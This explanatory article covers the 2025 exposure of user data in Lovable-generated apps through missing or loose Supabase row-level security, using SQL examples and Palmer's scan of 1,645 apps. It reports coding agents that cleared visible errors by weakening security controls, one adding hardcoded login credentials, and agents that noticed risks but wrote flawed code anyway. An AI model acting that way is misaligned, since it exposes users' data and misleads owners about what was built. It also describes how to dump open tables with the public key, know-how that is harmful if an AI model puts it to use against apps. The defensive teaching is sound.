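# Exposed Databases in Lovable Apps: Missing Row-Level Security on Supabase, 2025

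## How a Lovable app stored data, and what was meant to protect it

Lovable is a Swedish service that builds websites and web apps from plain-language requests, so its users don't need to know how to program. In March 2025, Matt Palmer and Kody Low, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found that many Lovable apps let any stranger read their users' data. They scanned 1,645 apps and found the problem in 170, according to Albergotti (2025) in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, an article for the news site Semafor. The apps stored that data with Supabase, a database hosting company, and the rules that should have limited who could read which rows were missing or wrong.

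Each app sends a key to the browser of everyone who opens it, and that key was enough for a stranger to reach the exposed data without a stolen password. The app is designed to send this key. Row-level security inside the database was meant to protect the data.

### What Lovable built

A Lovable user describes an app in a chat window, and a language model writes the code. Until May 2026 the result was a single-page app, a bundle of static files that a web host sends unchanged to every visitor. *Building apps using TanStack Start* (Hedin, 2026), Lovable's account of its later change of framework, describes a first visit to such an app. The host returns a nearly empty page that links to a script. The browser downloads and runs the script, then fetches the data to fill the page. Nearly all of the app's logic therefore runs on the visitor's machine, where the visitor can read and change it.

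A booking site has to store its bookings and tell one customer from another. Static files cannot store data, and Lovable at first offered neither storage nor sign-in. In *How Lovable's Supabase Integration Changed the Game*, a post on the company's blog, Alex (2025) recalls that Lovable began as a front-end-only tool, good for websites but limited for anything more. Lovable then added a connection to Supabase, which hosts databases that run on PostgreSQL (or Postgres), a long-established open-source database system. Supabase also provides sign-in, file storage and a place to run small server programs. Alex's reasons for the choice include the open-source code, the free tier and an interface that non-technical users could manage. Lovable also had a more practical reason, according to a Supabase customer story: its team had about ten people at the end of 2024 and could not build its own backend.

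The two companies date the integration differently. On 11 March 2025, Alex wrote that it had happened four months earlier, around November 2024, while Supabase gives January 2025. Either way, it was only a few months old when Palmer and Low started looking.

In the first version of the integration, Lovable wrote the database commands in SQL, the standard database language, and the user pasted them into an editor on Supabase's website. According to Lovable's *Connect to Supabase*, Lovable now shows the user the SQL, asks for approval in the chat and runs the commands itself. In both versions, the tables were created with SQL written by a model, not in Supabase's dashboard. Supabase's safety setting for new tables depended on which of these two methods was used, as the bookings example below illustrates.

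### With a server in between, and without one

When a customer books an appointment with a small business through a conventional web app, their browser sends a request to a program on the company's server. The program identifies the customer, writes the database query, runs it with a password that never leaves the server, and sends back the result. The browser never contacts the database directly, so the customer can get only the data that the program was written to fetch.

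A Lovable app of early 2025 did not use that program for ordinary reads and writes. Code in the browser composed the query and sent it to the Data API, a web interface that Supabase generates automatically from the tables in a database. Palmer's technical report on the flaw, *CVE-2025-48757*, describes apps that worked this way and relied exclusively on row-level security, a Postgres feature that limits which rows a given user may see, to keep the data private.

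A page titled "My bookings" may request only the signed-in customer's bookings. But the visitor's machine writes that request, including the restriction, so anyone can send the same request without it. Hiding a button or a page doesn't prevent this either, because a stranger can skip the app and send requests directly to the Data API.

Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer at the security firm SentinelOne, told Albergotti that the best practice is to keep users away from the database altogether. Albergotti compares the conventional design to delivering people's mail to their houses, and direct access to letting them wander around the post office while trying to stop them from taking someone else's letters. Stamos said direct access can work, but that the odds of doing it correctly are "extremely low". He also acknowledged that the conventional design can require a lot of computing.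 When he was chief security officer at Facebook, working out what each user could see used more computing resources than anything else the company did.

The direct design has real advantages. A rule inside the database applies however a request arrives, including through third-party tools, and Supabase's *Row Level Security* recommends such rules for that reason. The rule sits in one place, whereas a conventional app has to repeat its checks in every piece of server code that touches the table. The direct design also means that an app builder driven by a language model has one less layer of software to write and deploy.

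The two designs differ most in the effect of forgetting something. A conventional app doesn't expose phone numbers unless a programmer writes code that fetches them. A very common flaw is to write that code without checking who is asking, which exposes whatever that piece of code fetches. In the direct design, the Data API already serves the whole table and only the access rule restricts it, so forgetting the rule makes the whole table public.

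*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) concludes that this architecture shifts the security burden to whoever implements the app. With Lovable, that person had described the app in English and might never have heard of database roles.

Lovable apps could run code out of the visitor's reach in Supabase's "edge functions", small programs that run on Supabase's own machines. Hedin lists sending an email, calling a paid service and using a privileged database key as jobs that had to run there. An edge function could also have fetched bookings in the conventional way, but apps didn't have to use one for a plain list of bookings. Since 13 May 2026, new Lovable projects assemble their pages on a server and can keep server-only code next to the rest of the app. Older projects still run in the browser unless their owners upgrade them, and both kinds still keep their data in Supabase.

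### Why the public key is public

Every request to the Data API must include a key. In 2025 a Supabase project came with two, the "anon" key and the "service_role" key. Each was a JSON Web Token, a piece of text with a cryptographic signature. Supabase's *Understanding API Keys* shows that a decoded anon key contains only a role name, an issue date, and an expiry date about ten years later.

The anon key is public, and Lovable put it in the code that every visitor downloads, as Supabase intends. The service_role key is dangerous if exposed because it skips row-level security completely. Supabase works with GitHub, the code-hosting site, to find service_role keys in public code and revoke them. Anon keys don't need this scanning because they are already public in every app. Supabase's newer system calls the pair a "publishable" and a "secret" key, with the same roles as before, and the company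 is retiring the old names by the end of 2026.

The public key identifies the application, not the person using it, and everyone who opens the app has the same key. Supabase's *API keys* compares the publishable key to one taped to a building's front door that opens only the lobby. Trying to hide the key would be pointless, because the browser needs it to make requests, and any visitor can read those requests in the browser's network inspector. Supabase's *Securing your data* describes the anon key as "not a secret" and says to pair it with row-level security and narrow permissions.

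Finding an app's anon key exposes private data only if the database returns that data to someone holding the key. The key is safe to publish only when the database restricts access, so Supabase tells developers to confirm that row-level security is on for every table.

### One request, step by step

An invented example will serve here. Suppose Lovable has built a booking site and created this table for it:

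```sql
create table bookings (
  id       bigint primary key,
  user_id  uuid references auth.users,
  email    text,
  phone    text,
  paid     boolean
);
```

Three customers have signed up and made a booking each. Real user IDs are long random strings, shortened here to two characters.

| id | user_id | email | phone | paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | ana@example.com | 555-0101 | true |
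| 2 | b2 | ben@example.com | 555-0102 | false |
| 3 | c3 | carla@example.com | 555-0103 | true |

Ana signs in and opens "My bookings". Her browser sends something like this:

```
GET /rest/v1/bookings?select=*&user_id=eq.a1
apikey: (the public key)
Authorization: Bearer (Ana's sign-in token)
```

The first line requests every column of the rows in bookings whose user_id equals a1. What follows happens on Supabase's side.

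1. The request reaches PostgREST, the open-source program behind the Data API. It verifies the signature on Ana's sign-in token, another JSON Web Token, which Supabase's sign-in service issued to her and which holds her user ID and a role. If she had edited the token to give herself a better role, the signature would no longer match and PostgREST would reject it.

2. PostgREST switches to the database role that the token names, for the length of this one request. Ana is signed in, so the role is "authenticated". A signed-out visitor has no sign-in token, and the anon key stands in for one; the role written in it is "anon".

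3. Postgres checks whether that role has a grant, meaning permission to perform this kind of operation on this table at all. Without one the request ends here, with a "permission denied" error.

4. If row-level security is on for the table, Postgres tests each row against the table's policies and withholds every row that fails. If it is off, Postgres skips this step.

5. PostgREST returns whatever rows are left.

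PostgREST's *Authentication* sets out the principle that the program only establishes who is calling, while the database makes every decision about what the caller may do. The first two steps would not, and should not, turn away a stranger with a public key.

The stranger has the key, the address and the table name from the network inspector. They resend Ana's request without her sign-in token or the filter `user_id=eq.a1`. The request is well formed and the key is valid, and it gets the role `anon`. Whether it succeeds now depends on steps 3 and 4.

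### Grants: who may use the table at all

The grant check would have stopped the stranger if the anon role had lacked a grant on bookings, but Supabase's old defaults gave it one. Supabase (2026) described these defaults when it began to withdraw them. In a project with ordinary settings, anon, authenticated and service_role all received select, insert, update and delete on every table in the "public" schema. These are the SQL commands for reading, adding, changing and removing rows. A schema is a named compartment within a database. Postgres puts tables in the one named "public" unless someone chooses another, and the name was not meant to describe who had access.

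The bookings table above names no schema, so it is created in the public schema, where anyone has permission to read and write to it without signing in. The April 2025 version of Supabase's *Securing your API* told developers that any table they created in the public schema would be accessible through the Data API. Supabase deliberately set this default so that developers could use a new table from the browser immediately. Row-level security would then control each user's access, provided that someone had switched it on.

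The role names can mislead. "Authenticated" means only that a person has signed in, and on an app with open registration, anyone can create an account and do so. The anon key also doesn't limit its holder to the anon role. Ana sends the same public key before and after she signs in, but her requests use the authenticated role once they include her token.

### Row-level security: which rows

Row-level security belongs to Postgres itself, and its starting position is off. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* spells out the consequence: a table has no policies by default, so a role with access to the table has equal access to all its rows. One command changes that:

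```sql
alter table bookings enable row level security;
```

After this command, a role can reach a row only if a policy allows it. No policy exists yet, so Postgres denies access by default, and neither the stranger nor Ana gets any rows. The grants are still in place, but they are no longer enough on their own.

Postgres leaves row-level security off by default. Supabase turned it on for tables created through the forms in its dashboard, but told developers to enable it themselves for tables created in the SQL editor or by any other route. Lovable created its tables with SQL, so they were protected only if Lovable wrote the extra line that enabled row-level security or the user knew to add it.

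The line alone gives a safe app that does not work, since Ana's page is now blank. The app needs a policy, one rule stating who may do what to which rows. This one limits each customer to their own bookings:

```sql
create policy "Customers can view their own bookings"
on bookings for select
to authenticated
using ( auth.uid() = user_id );
```

It applies to reading (`for select`) and to signed-in users (`to authenticated`). The condition in the last line does the work. `auth.uid()` is a function that Supabase provides; it returns the user ID from the sign-in token of whoever sent the request. Supabase suggests thinking of a policy as a WHERE clause, SQL's way of filtering rows, that Postgres adds to every query. When Ana requests the whole table, Postgres in effect runs:

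```sql
select * from bookings where auth.uid() = user_id;
```

For Ana, `auth.uid()` is a1, so only row 1 passes. Postgres applies the policy before any condition in the query itself, so she gets only that row even if she removes the user_id filter from her browser's request. She cannot remove the policy, because it is in the database.

The stranger gets no rows because the policy applies only to signed-in users and no other policy grants the anon role access. Without the `to authenticated` line, the policy would apply to the stranger too, but the query would still return nothing. For a signed-out visitor, `auth.uid()` is null, SQL's marker for a missing value. A comparison with null is never true, and Postgres returns only the rows for which the policy's condition is true.

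With the old default grants in place, the possibilities look like this.

| Who sends the request | Row-level security off | On, with no policy | On, with the policy above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-out stranger (anon) | Reads all 3 rows; can add, change and delete rows | Reads nothing, changes nothing | Reads nothing, changes nothing |
| Ana, signed in (authenticated) | Reads all 3 rows; can add, change and delete rows | Reads nothing, changes nothing | Reads row 1; changes nothing |
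| Server code (service_role) | Reads and changes all 3 rows | Reads and changes all 3 rows | Reads and changes all 3 rows |

The first column describes an exposed table, where a stranger with only the public key can read or change rows that the app's owner did not mean to open. Ana can read Ben's phone number whether or not she signs in, and so can someone who has never registered.

The bottom row is always the same because the service_role role has a Postgres attribute that exempts it from row-level security. An edge function that uses the service_role key must therefore check for itself who is making the request, as a conventional server does. Supabase's administrative role, "postgres", has the same exemption. A query that the site's owner runs under that role on Supabase's website returns all three rows in every one of these configurations, so it doesn't show the owner what a stranger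 can see.

The app's behavior also reveals little about whether its data is protected. The most dangerous of the three configurations, with row-level security off, looks finished with no further work. "My bookings" works perfectly for Ana because her browser requests only her rows and gets them. With row-level security on and no policy, the page is blank, and no error message explains why. Supabase tells developers who are troubleshooting that a missing grant produces an error, while a policy that matches no rows produces an empty result. An empty table would also return an empty result.

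### Changing rows, and a limit of the method

The old grants covered writing as well as reading. With row-level security off, a stranger could mark Ben's booking as paid, or delete it. Supabase did have one safeguard for writes, an extension that rejects any update or delete request without a filter. It is meant to prevent accidents, such as wiping a table by mistake, and anyone acting on purpose can get past it by supplying a filter.

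The policy above deals with reading alone. Adding, changing and deleting stay forbidden until a policy permits them, which is why Ana "changes nothing" in the last column. Suppose the owner now wants customers to be able to correct their own phone numbers, and Lovable adds this:

```sql
create policy "Customers can update their own bookings"
on bookings for update
to authenticated
using ( auth.uid() = user_id )
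with check ( auth.uid() = user_id );
```

An update policy can have two conditions. The `using` condition checks the existing row, so Ana cannot change Ben's booking. To stop her from reassigning her own booking to Ben, `with check` checks the row as it would be after the update.

She can, however, set `paid` to true. Both conditions check only `user_id`, and row-level security applies to whole rows, so it cannot allow changes to `phone` while blocking changes to `paid`. Palmer warns about rows that mix harmless and sensitive information, and suggests separate tables with separate policies, or moving the operation to server code. The other remedy is to use grants, which can apply to single columns. A developer can revoke the authenticated role's general permission to update bookings, then grant it permission to update only `phone`.

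If a table has several ordinary policies for the same operation, Postgres allows access to a row when any one of them allows it. Suppose the owner wants the site to show which appointments are taken, and someone adds a second read policy that covers signed-out visitors as well as customers. Its condition is `using (true)`, which every row satisfies. The stranger can then read all three email addresses and phone numbers again, even though the original policy is still there and anyone who checks will find row-level security switched on.

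## How tables in generated apps ended up open

A table can stay open after someone switches on row-level security, as bookings did because of its extra `using (true)` policy. Palmer attributes the flaw in Lovable apps to "missing or insufficient" policies, and a policy can be insufficient in several ways. Faults outside a table's policies can also leave it open. The same three bookings, belonging to Ana, Ben and Carla, illustrate who gains access in each case.

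### Row-level security left off

In the simplest case, the model writes the SQL that creates the table but leaves out the line that enables row-level security. Under Supabase's old default grants, strangers can then read from and write to the table.

The model may also write good policies but omit the line that enables row-level security. Postgres then stores the policies but does not apply them. Someone skimming the SQL sees a rule that limits customers to their own bookings, but the table is as open as before. Adding policies doesn't revoke any grants either, and Supabase's current guide tells developers to do that separately.

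Even a protected table can leak through a view, which is a stored query that other queries can treat as a table. Suppose the owner asks for a calendar page and the model creates a view of bookings for it. By default, Postgres runs a view with its creator's permissions. On Supabase the creator is normally the administrative role, which is exempt from row-level security, so anyone granted access to the view can read all three rows. Setting `security_invoker = true` makes Postgres use the requester's permissions instead. *AI Agents Know About Supabase* (Supabase, 2026) reports repeatedly seeing views created without this setting by coding agents, which are language models that write files and run commands on their own.

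### A policy that admits everyone

```sql
create policy "Allow access"
on bookings
using ( true );
```

This policy specifies no operation or role, so Postgres applies it to all of them. It also has no `with check` condition, so the `using` condition decides which new rows Postgres will accept, according to Postgres Pro's *CREATE POLICY*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual page. The stranger can therefore read, add, change and delete bookings, as if row-level security were off.

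Adding `for select` to the policy would stop a stranger from writing to the table, but they could still read the phone numbers. Adding `to authenticated` would keep them out only until they created an account.

The condition `using (true)` is right for data that is meant to be public. In 2024, the first read policy in Supabase's guide to row-level security used it to let signed-out visitors see user profiles. The example table held only two IDs and the URL of a profile picture. On a bookings table, the same condition makes everyone's email address and phone number public. Official examples like this are probably in coding models' training data, but that doesn't show where any particular app's policy came from.

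### A loose rule for signed-out visitors

The earlier policy for showing taken appointments covered customers as well as visitors. A version for visitors alone, added beside the sound policy for customers, is easier to overlook:

```sql
create policy "Visitors can see taken appointments"
on bookings for select
to anon
using ( true );
```

The stranger can now read all three rows, and so can Ana if she signs out. While signed in, she still gets only her own, because her requests run under the authenticated role and the new policy covers only anon. An owner who tests the site by signing in as Ana won't be able to fetch Ben's booking, and may reasonably conclude that the table is safe.

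If the owner of an app asks for tighter access and the model adds a stricter policy beside a loose one, the loose policy still admits the same rows. According to the PostgreSQL manual, Postgres combines ordinary policies, which it calls permissive, with "or", so a row needs to satisfy only one of them. Restrictive policies are combined with "and". To tighten access, the model has to remove the loose policy or declare the new one `as restrictive`.

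Guest bookings cause a subtler version of the problem. Suppose a site lets people book without an account and stores their rows with an empty `user_id`. A policy that lets signed-out visitors read rows with an empty `user_id` exposes all guest bookings to every signed-out visitor, even if it was meant to show guests only their own. Signed-out visitors all send the same public key, so the policy has no user ID to distinguish them by.

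### A check written backwards

Who can read the rows under an inverted condition depends on how it is inverted. With `auth.uid() <> user_id`, where `<>` means "is not equal to", Ana can read Ben's and Carla's bookings but not her own. The stranger can't read any, because a comparison with a missing user ID is never true. With `auth.uid() is null`, the stranger can read all three rows and Ana can't read any.

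The tech entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined an education app built with Lovable and published his findings in February 2026. The app had 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, and exposed more than 18,000 user records, according to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*. Khan described the main mistake as "if you're a logged-in user, deny access". People who had not signed in could view all user data, delete accounts, change credit balances, send bulk email and access courses and grade submissions.

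Lovable had featured the app on its Discover page, and the app had more than 100,000 views, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. That article reports that the app exposed 18,697 records, including 4,538 student accounts from institutions such as UC Berkeley and UC Davis. Some of the users were probably minors. *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* (2026) reports that the app exposed full personal information for 870 people.

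The backwards check was in an authentication function, not a table policy, according to SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak*. It was meant to keep out non-administrators, and the same error recurred in several functions. An ordinary user who signed in and was refused would see the correct result, so only a signed-in administrator would notice anything wrong. This may explain how the error survived in such a popular app.

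Khan blamed AI-generated code that nobody had properly reviewed. Lovable's security chief replied that the project included code Lovable had not generated and a database Lovable did not host. The case shows what an inverted check can do in a live app but is weaker evidence about the code Lovable's own model writes.

### A column the row's owner should not control

Ana is allowed to see and edit her own booking, so the update policy described earlier also lets her mark it as paid. Palmer lists changing payment status among the things an attacker could do to affected apps. The sample data in his report has a payment status in the same row as an email address.

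Reading raises the same problem. If the owner adds a `staff_notes` column to bookings and writes "often cancels" beside Ana's name, Ana can read it, even if no page in the app displays it. Her browser can request any column of a row she is allowed to read.

Letting users edit their own rows can expose other people's data when a column in those rows controls permissions. Suppose each customer has a row in a `profiles` table, with a name, a phone number and an `is_staff` column, and can edit that row. If a policy on bookings lets anyone with `is_staff` set to true read every booking, a customer can change that value and read them all, although each policy seems reasonable on its own. Supabase warns of the same mistake with `user_metadata`, a part of each user's sign-in record that the user can edit. Developers should base permissions on `app_metadata`, which the user can't edit.

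### Server functions outside the policies

An edge function often uses the service_role key, which skips row-level security. For example, a function might collect the day's bookings for the owner each morning. If it doesn't check who is calling, anyone who finds its address can get the whole list, even if the policies on the bookings table are sound. The function has to check that the caller is the owner, because checking only that the caller has signed in would still let in other signed-in users, such as Ana.

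A function can also leak a secret that isn't stored in any table, such as the key to a paid text-message service. Palmer found keys and tokens for Google Maps, Gemini and eBay in exposed tables, and advises developers to store such credentials on the server. This doesn't protect a key if the function sends it to the browser so the browser can call the paid service, because every visitor can then copy it.

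In *Introducing Supabase Evals*, Supabase (2026) notes that coding agents still write the sign-in check for edge functions by hand, although the company now offers a library for it. Each time an agent writes the check for another function, it could leave something out.

### Why the apps looked finished

Ana's "My bookings" page requests only the rows with her user ID. In most of these cases, the page looks exactly as it should.

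| Fault | What Ana sees on "My bookings" | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| Row-level security off | Her booking | Every row, to anyone, for reading and writing |
| `using (true)` for all roles and operations | Her booking | Every row, to anyone, for reading and writing |
| Loose read policy for signed-out visitors | Her booking | Every row, to anyone signed out, for reading |
| Inverted read policy (`auth.uid() is null`) | A blank page | Every row, to anyone signed out, for reading |
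| Update policy that covers `paid` | Her booking | The payment status of her own booking |
| Server function with no check on the caller | Her booking | Whatever the function returns or does |

Testing an app's visible features can confirm that a user sees her own booking, but not that the booking is hidden from everyone else, because no page in the app requests other users' bookings. Checking this requires sending a request that the app itself would never send.

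The owner is even less likely to notice an open table while testing the app, because there is often only one account and every booking in the table is a test booking made from it. A page that lists the entire table therefore looks right until a second customer signs up. A page that filters its request to the current user's bookings still looks right after that, even though the table is open.

### What the request leaves out

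A person asking for a booking site might write that customers should be able to sign up, book an appointment and see their bookings. The person describes what customers can do but doesn't add that one customer must not see another's phone number, because that seems too obvious to state.

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) measured how common security flaws are in vibe-coded apps, which people make by describing software to a model and using what it writes with little or no review. They collected 9,041 open-source apps made almost entirely with Lovable or with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and chose 200 at random from those that were live on the web. AI agents audited the code, and two of the researchers checked each remaining possible flaw by hand, confirming 1,186 vulnerabilities. The most common kind was broken access control,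 which lets people reach data or actions they shouldn't. It affected 64% of the sampled apps.

The researchers then used the code and its history to work out how each flaw arose. They attributed 658 flaws (55.5%) to "hidden security rules", which are requirements that a safe app has to meet but that the user's request did not state. Leaving out such a rule often has no visible effect. Besides missing access controls, the category includes failures to scramble stored passwords or to clean up text before displaying it.

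Access control is harder to infer than those other rules. Cleaning up text is good practice on any website, but who may read a booking depends on the business. A sports club may want its members to see who has reserved each court, while a clinic must keep its patients' names from one another, and both could use the same table design. *ABSENTIA* (2026), a paper on detecting broken access control in source code, contrasts this with injection, an attack that hides commands in an app's input. What counts as an injection flaw depends only on the programming language and its libraries, while the correct access rule differs from app to app. Automated scanners also have difficulty inferring that rule.

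A test by the security firm Tenzai fits this account. According to SecurityWeek, the firm had five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin) each build the same three apps from identical prompts. The 15 apps had 70 vulnerabilities, according to the researchers' abstract for AppSec Day Israel (2026). None was an exploitable case of SQL injection or of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a page to run their code. The agents handled authorization badly as soon as the rules became complex, even though the prompts described those rules clearly and in detail. The small sample may partly explain the absence of injection flaws, since Deng and colleagues found them in 54% of the apps they audited.

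### How an empty page leads to a loose rule

The owner hears about a rule that is too strict because users complain. If the bookings table has row-level security but no policy, Ana sees a blank page and reports it. An update can fail just as confusingly. Postgres requires a read policy as well as an update policy to change a row. According to Supabase, if the read policy is missing, the update affects no rows and produces no error. Ana could save a new phone number and get no error, even though the number hadn't changed.

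Supabase (2026) writes in *Are Supabase docs agent-friendly?*, "Get RLS wrong and nothing throws an error." If a rule is too loose, the app's owner may learn of the exposure only after someone else has found it.

An app's owner might type "the bookings page is empty, please fix it". The model could write a policy that compares `auth.uid()` with `user_id`, write `using (true)`, or turn row-level security off. Any of these makes a signed-in user's bookings reappear, and an owner who can't read SQL can't tell them apart. Because people complain only when access is too tight, repeated fixes tend to loosen the rules.

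Deng and colleagues traced 100 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities in their study to repairs like this, in which an agent cleared a visible error by weakening or bypassing a security control. Most were access control failures, and the researchers rated 77% of them high or critical in severity. In one app, the agent responded to an error from Supabase's sign-in service by adding a second way to log in, with a username and password written into the code.

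### Whether models add the protection unasked

Deng and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether a model makes the same omissions regularly or only by chance, which an audit of finished apps can't show. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities they had collected, restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. No prompt revealed the relevant security requirement. In the baseline set-up, GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, received a short request like one a non-expert might write. Seven other set-ups each changed one thing. The researchers ran every task three times in each set-up, for a total of 1,680 runs, and checked by hand whether the same flaw or a similar one had reappeared.

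| Set-up | Flaw returned, all 70 tasks | Flaw returned, 22 tasks with an unstated security rule |
|---|---|---|
| Short request, mid-range model | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% | 40.9% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| Request adds "write well-structured code" | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| Request adds "review your changes" | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Request adds "ready for production" | 11.0% | 6.1% |
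| Agent has general security instructions | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% | 36.4% |

Asking for production-ready code cut the rate by more than half, and by three quarters where the security rule was unstated. The phrase contains no information about security, so the model must already have been able to write the safer version, but a short request often didn't prompt it to. Using the stronger model instead of the mid-range one made almost no difference.

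The detailed technical requests produced the worst results. The researchers concluded from the records of the runs that the agent followed such instructions more literally and used less judgment. Under the short request, the tasks that had originally gone wrong through a careless repair were the most likely to go wrong again, in 13 of 27 runs.

In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw came back, the agent had noted the risk at some point but still wrote the flawed code. Often it left a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem. A professional programmer might act on a comment in the code, but the typical Lovable user would never open the file.

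These percentages don't give the share of new apps that will have a flaw, because the researchers chose only tasks that had already gone wrong once. They also give no separate figure for access control. The models were more than a year newer than anything available to Lovable in March 2025, and none of the runs used Lovable's own agent. The comparisons between set-ups are more reliable than the rates, because every set-up was given the same tasks.

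Asking the model for security also seems to help. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 build six web apps twice, once from a plain description and once from the same description followed by a list of general security requirements. One requirement was to check each user's right to each resource and to refuse access by default. The plain versions had 51 confirmed flaws, and the versions with security requirements had 24. The plain versions also had all 13 flaws that Andročec rated high or critical, including an administrator's log that anyone could read without signing in. He built each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

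Supabase's own tests come closest to the problem with bookings. In April 2026 it gave agents six tasks, one of which was to create a view that respects row-level security. Supabase reports that the four models it tested scored between 42% and 71% without help, and that every model set `security_invoker` correctly when given a short set of written instructions. The company concluded that the models could already use the setting but failed to identify when it was needed. In a newer benchmark in July, Supabase found that Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 passed every app-building task without extra instructions, while three other models scored between 78% and 89%. The rise in scores doesn't measure progress exactly, because the tasks differed and agents that failed in July could try once more before grading.

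A third test, which Supabase described in August, used a prompt written as if by a user with no technical knowledge who wanted a shared to-do list and a public weather dashboard. The prompt asked the agent to set up the database access rules and pointed it to Supabase's guide to row-level security, so the test did not show whether the agent would have added rules unprompted. In the first run, signed-out visitors could still add, change and delete data in all six tables, including the weather readings, which they had no reason to edit, because the agent had left the default grants in place. Supabase added the commands that revoke those grants to the guide, and the agent then passed that check. Leftover grants give no access while row-level security blocks the operation, but a single loose policy added later would be enough to open the table.

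## The March 2025 discovery and the scan of 1,645 apps

Matt Palmer, who worked in developer relations at Replit, found his first open table in a Lovable app at 1:27 p.m. on 20 March 2025. The app was a site called Linkable.

### Linkable

Linkable turned a person's LinkedIn profile into a personal website. Palmer inspected the requests that the site sent from his browser, changed one of the queries and sent it again. Supabase returned everything in the site's `users` table, including the email addresses of about 500 people who had used Linkable. Palmer has not published the original request, but a change of this kind looks roughly like this:

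```
GET /rest/v1/users?select=email&id=eq.65cf    (sent by the page)
GET /rest/v1/users?select=*                   (sent by the stranger)
```

The second line drops the filter on `id` and asks for the whole table.

Palmer and his colleague Kody Low at first thought the problem was an exposed API key, but this was the anon key, which is meant to be public. Palmer later corrected the diagnosis to missing row-level security on the `users` table. Replacing the key would have left the table open.

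Palmer posted about the problem on X the same day. Lovable denied the problem existed, then deleted its posts and took Linkable down. The site later came back with a $2 fee.

### From one site to 1,645

Low looked at other projects that Lovable featured and found the same weakness in several. Their endpoints, the web addresses an app sends requests to, returned usernames, email addresses and other personal details. One project had left its whole `profiles` table open. To find out how common the weakness was, the two needed a long list of Lovable apps.

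In February 2025, Lovable opened a showcase called Lovable Launched, where people could submit the apps they had made and look for their first users. In *Lovable Launched*, the announcement on the product-listing site Product Hunt, Perez mentioned that Lovable had built the entire showcase with its own tool. The showcase had the same row-level security flaw as some customers' apps. Palmer and Low altered a request to one of its endpoints and obtained information on every listed project from Lovable's own Supabase database.

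They then wrote a script that did three things for each app on the list:

1. It opened the app's homepage and captured the requests that the page sent.
2. It kept the requests that went to outside services, such as Supabase.
3. It altered each of those requests to ask for all the data at the same endpoint, and sent it.

The scan finished on 21 March, a day after the discovery at Linkable. Palmer reports 303 endpoints with inadequate row-level security in 170 of the 1,645 projects (10.3%), an average of 1.8 per affected project.

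Palmer's email to Lovable that day lists names, phone numbers, subscriptions, payment details, API keys and Google Maps tokens among the exposed data. Palmer's later advisory adds transaction records. Some of the keys belonged to accounts with AI services, and Albergotti points out that a thief could have used them to run up charges for the apps' owners. Palmer gives no breakdown by type, so it is unclear how many of the 170 apps exposed phone numbers or payment details and how many exposed only less sensitive data.

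### Tables and functions

Palmer published six of the addresses, with the project names removed. Only three of them are tables.

| End of the address | What it is | What decides who gets the data |
|---|---|---|
| `/rest/v1/users` | Table | Grants and row-level security |
| `/rest/v1/transactions` | Table | Grants and row-level security |
| `/rest/v1/subscriptions` | Table | Grants and row-level security |
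| `/rest/v1/rpc/get_gemini_api_key` | Database function | Permission to call it, and its own code |
| `/functions/v1/get-google-maps-token` | Edge function | Its own check on the caller |
| `/functions/v1/refresh-ebay-token` | Edge function | Its own check on the caller |

A database function is code stored in Postgres that a browser can call by name through the Data API. Every role can call a new function unless someone revokes that permission, according to PostgREST's *Database Authorization*. Row-level security can't be set on a function, but it can affect what the function returns. A function normally runs with the caller's permissions, so the policies on any table it reads apply to a stranger who calls it. If a developer marks the function `security definer`, it runs with its owner's permissions instead and, on Supabase, usually skips row-level security, as a view does by default.

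The function `get_gemini_api_key` could therefore have exposed a key to Gemini, Google's AI model, in at least three ways. It might have read the key from an open table, it might have used its owner's permissions to read the key from a protected table, or its code might have contained the key. Row-level security would have helped only in the first case. In the other two, the app's owner would have had to stop strangers from calling the function, or delete it.

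In an earlier version of its API guide, Supabase told developers to enable row-level security on "all tables, views, and functions" in the public schema. It now says that row-level security does not apply to functions, and advises developers to limit each function to the roles that need to call it.

Row-level security policies protect edge functions less directly, because the functions run outside the database. If a function queries a table, it can pass along the caller's sign-in token, and Supabase then applies that caller's policies to the query. But a function that only fetches a token for Google Maps or eBay may not query a table, in which case no policy applies. Supabase's *Securing Edge Functions* explains that Supabase rejects calls without a valid token by default. In 2025, however, the anon key was a valid token, so a stranger could pass that check with the key from the homepage.

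The 303 endpoints included functions as well as tables, and some of the tables may have had row-level security switched on, since Palmer also counted projects that had set it up incorrectly. He does not say how many endpoints fell into each group. The leaks also varied in seriousness. A Google Maps key often has to reach the browser to draw a map, and its owner can restrict it to a single website, whereas a Gemini key lets anyone who copies it send requests at the owner's expense.

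### What the 10.3% measures

The scan probably missed some open tables. It looked only at homepages, and a booking site's homepage may show a photograph and a sign-in button without requesting any bookings. In a formal letter to Lovable in April, Palmer described login and profile pages as especially good places to find the flaw, but the script opened neither. Palmer also explained that an attacker can replace the table name in a captured request, but the script, as Palmer describes it, tried only the endpoints that the homepage had contacted.

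The script never signed in, so it could not find tables that were closed to anonymous visitors but open to anyone with an account. It also tested only whether it could read tables, so it would have missed any that let anonymous visitors add or delete rows but not read them.

Another reason is that some of the 1,645 apps had no tables to expose. Connecting a database was optional in Lovable, and a simple website does not need one. Palmer does not report how many apps had no database. If half had none, for example, the 170 affected apps would make up about 21% of the rest.

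The count may be too high, mainly because some of the data may have been public on purpose. A shop's homepage loads its products, and a consultant's may load testimonials. Letting anyone request all of those rows harms nobody. Some homepages probably requested the whole table already, so the script's altered request would have been the same as the original. Palmer describes no step in which he or Low checked what each app's owner had intended. He withheld the script to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't see what counted as a failure.

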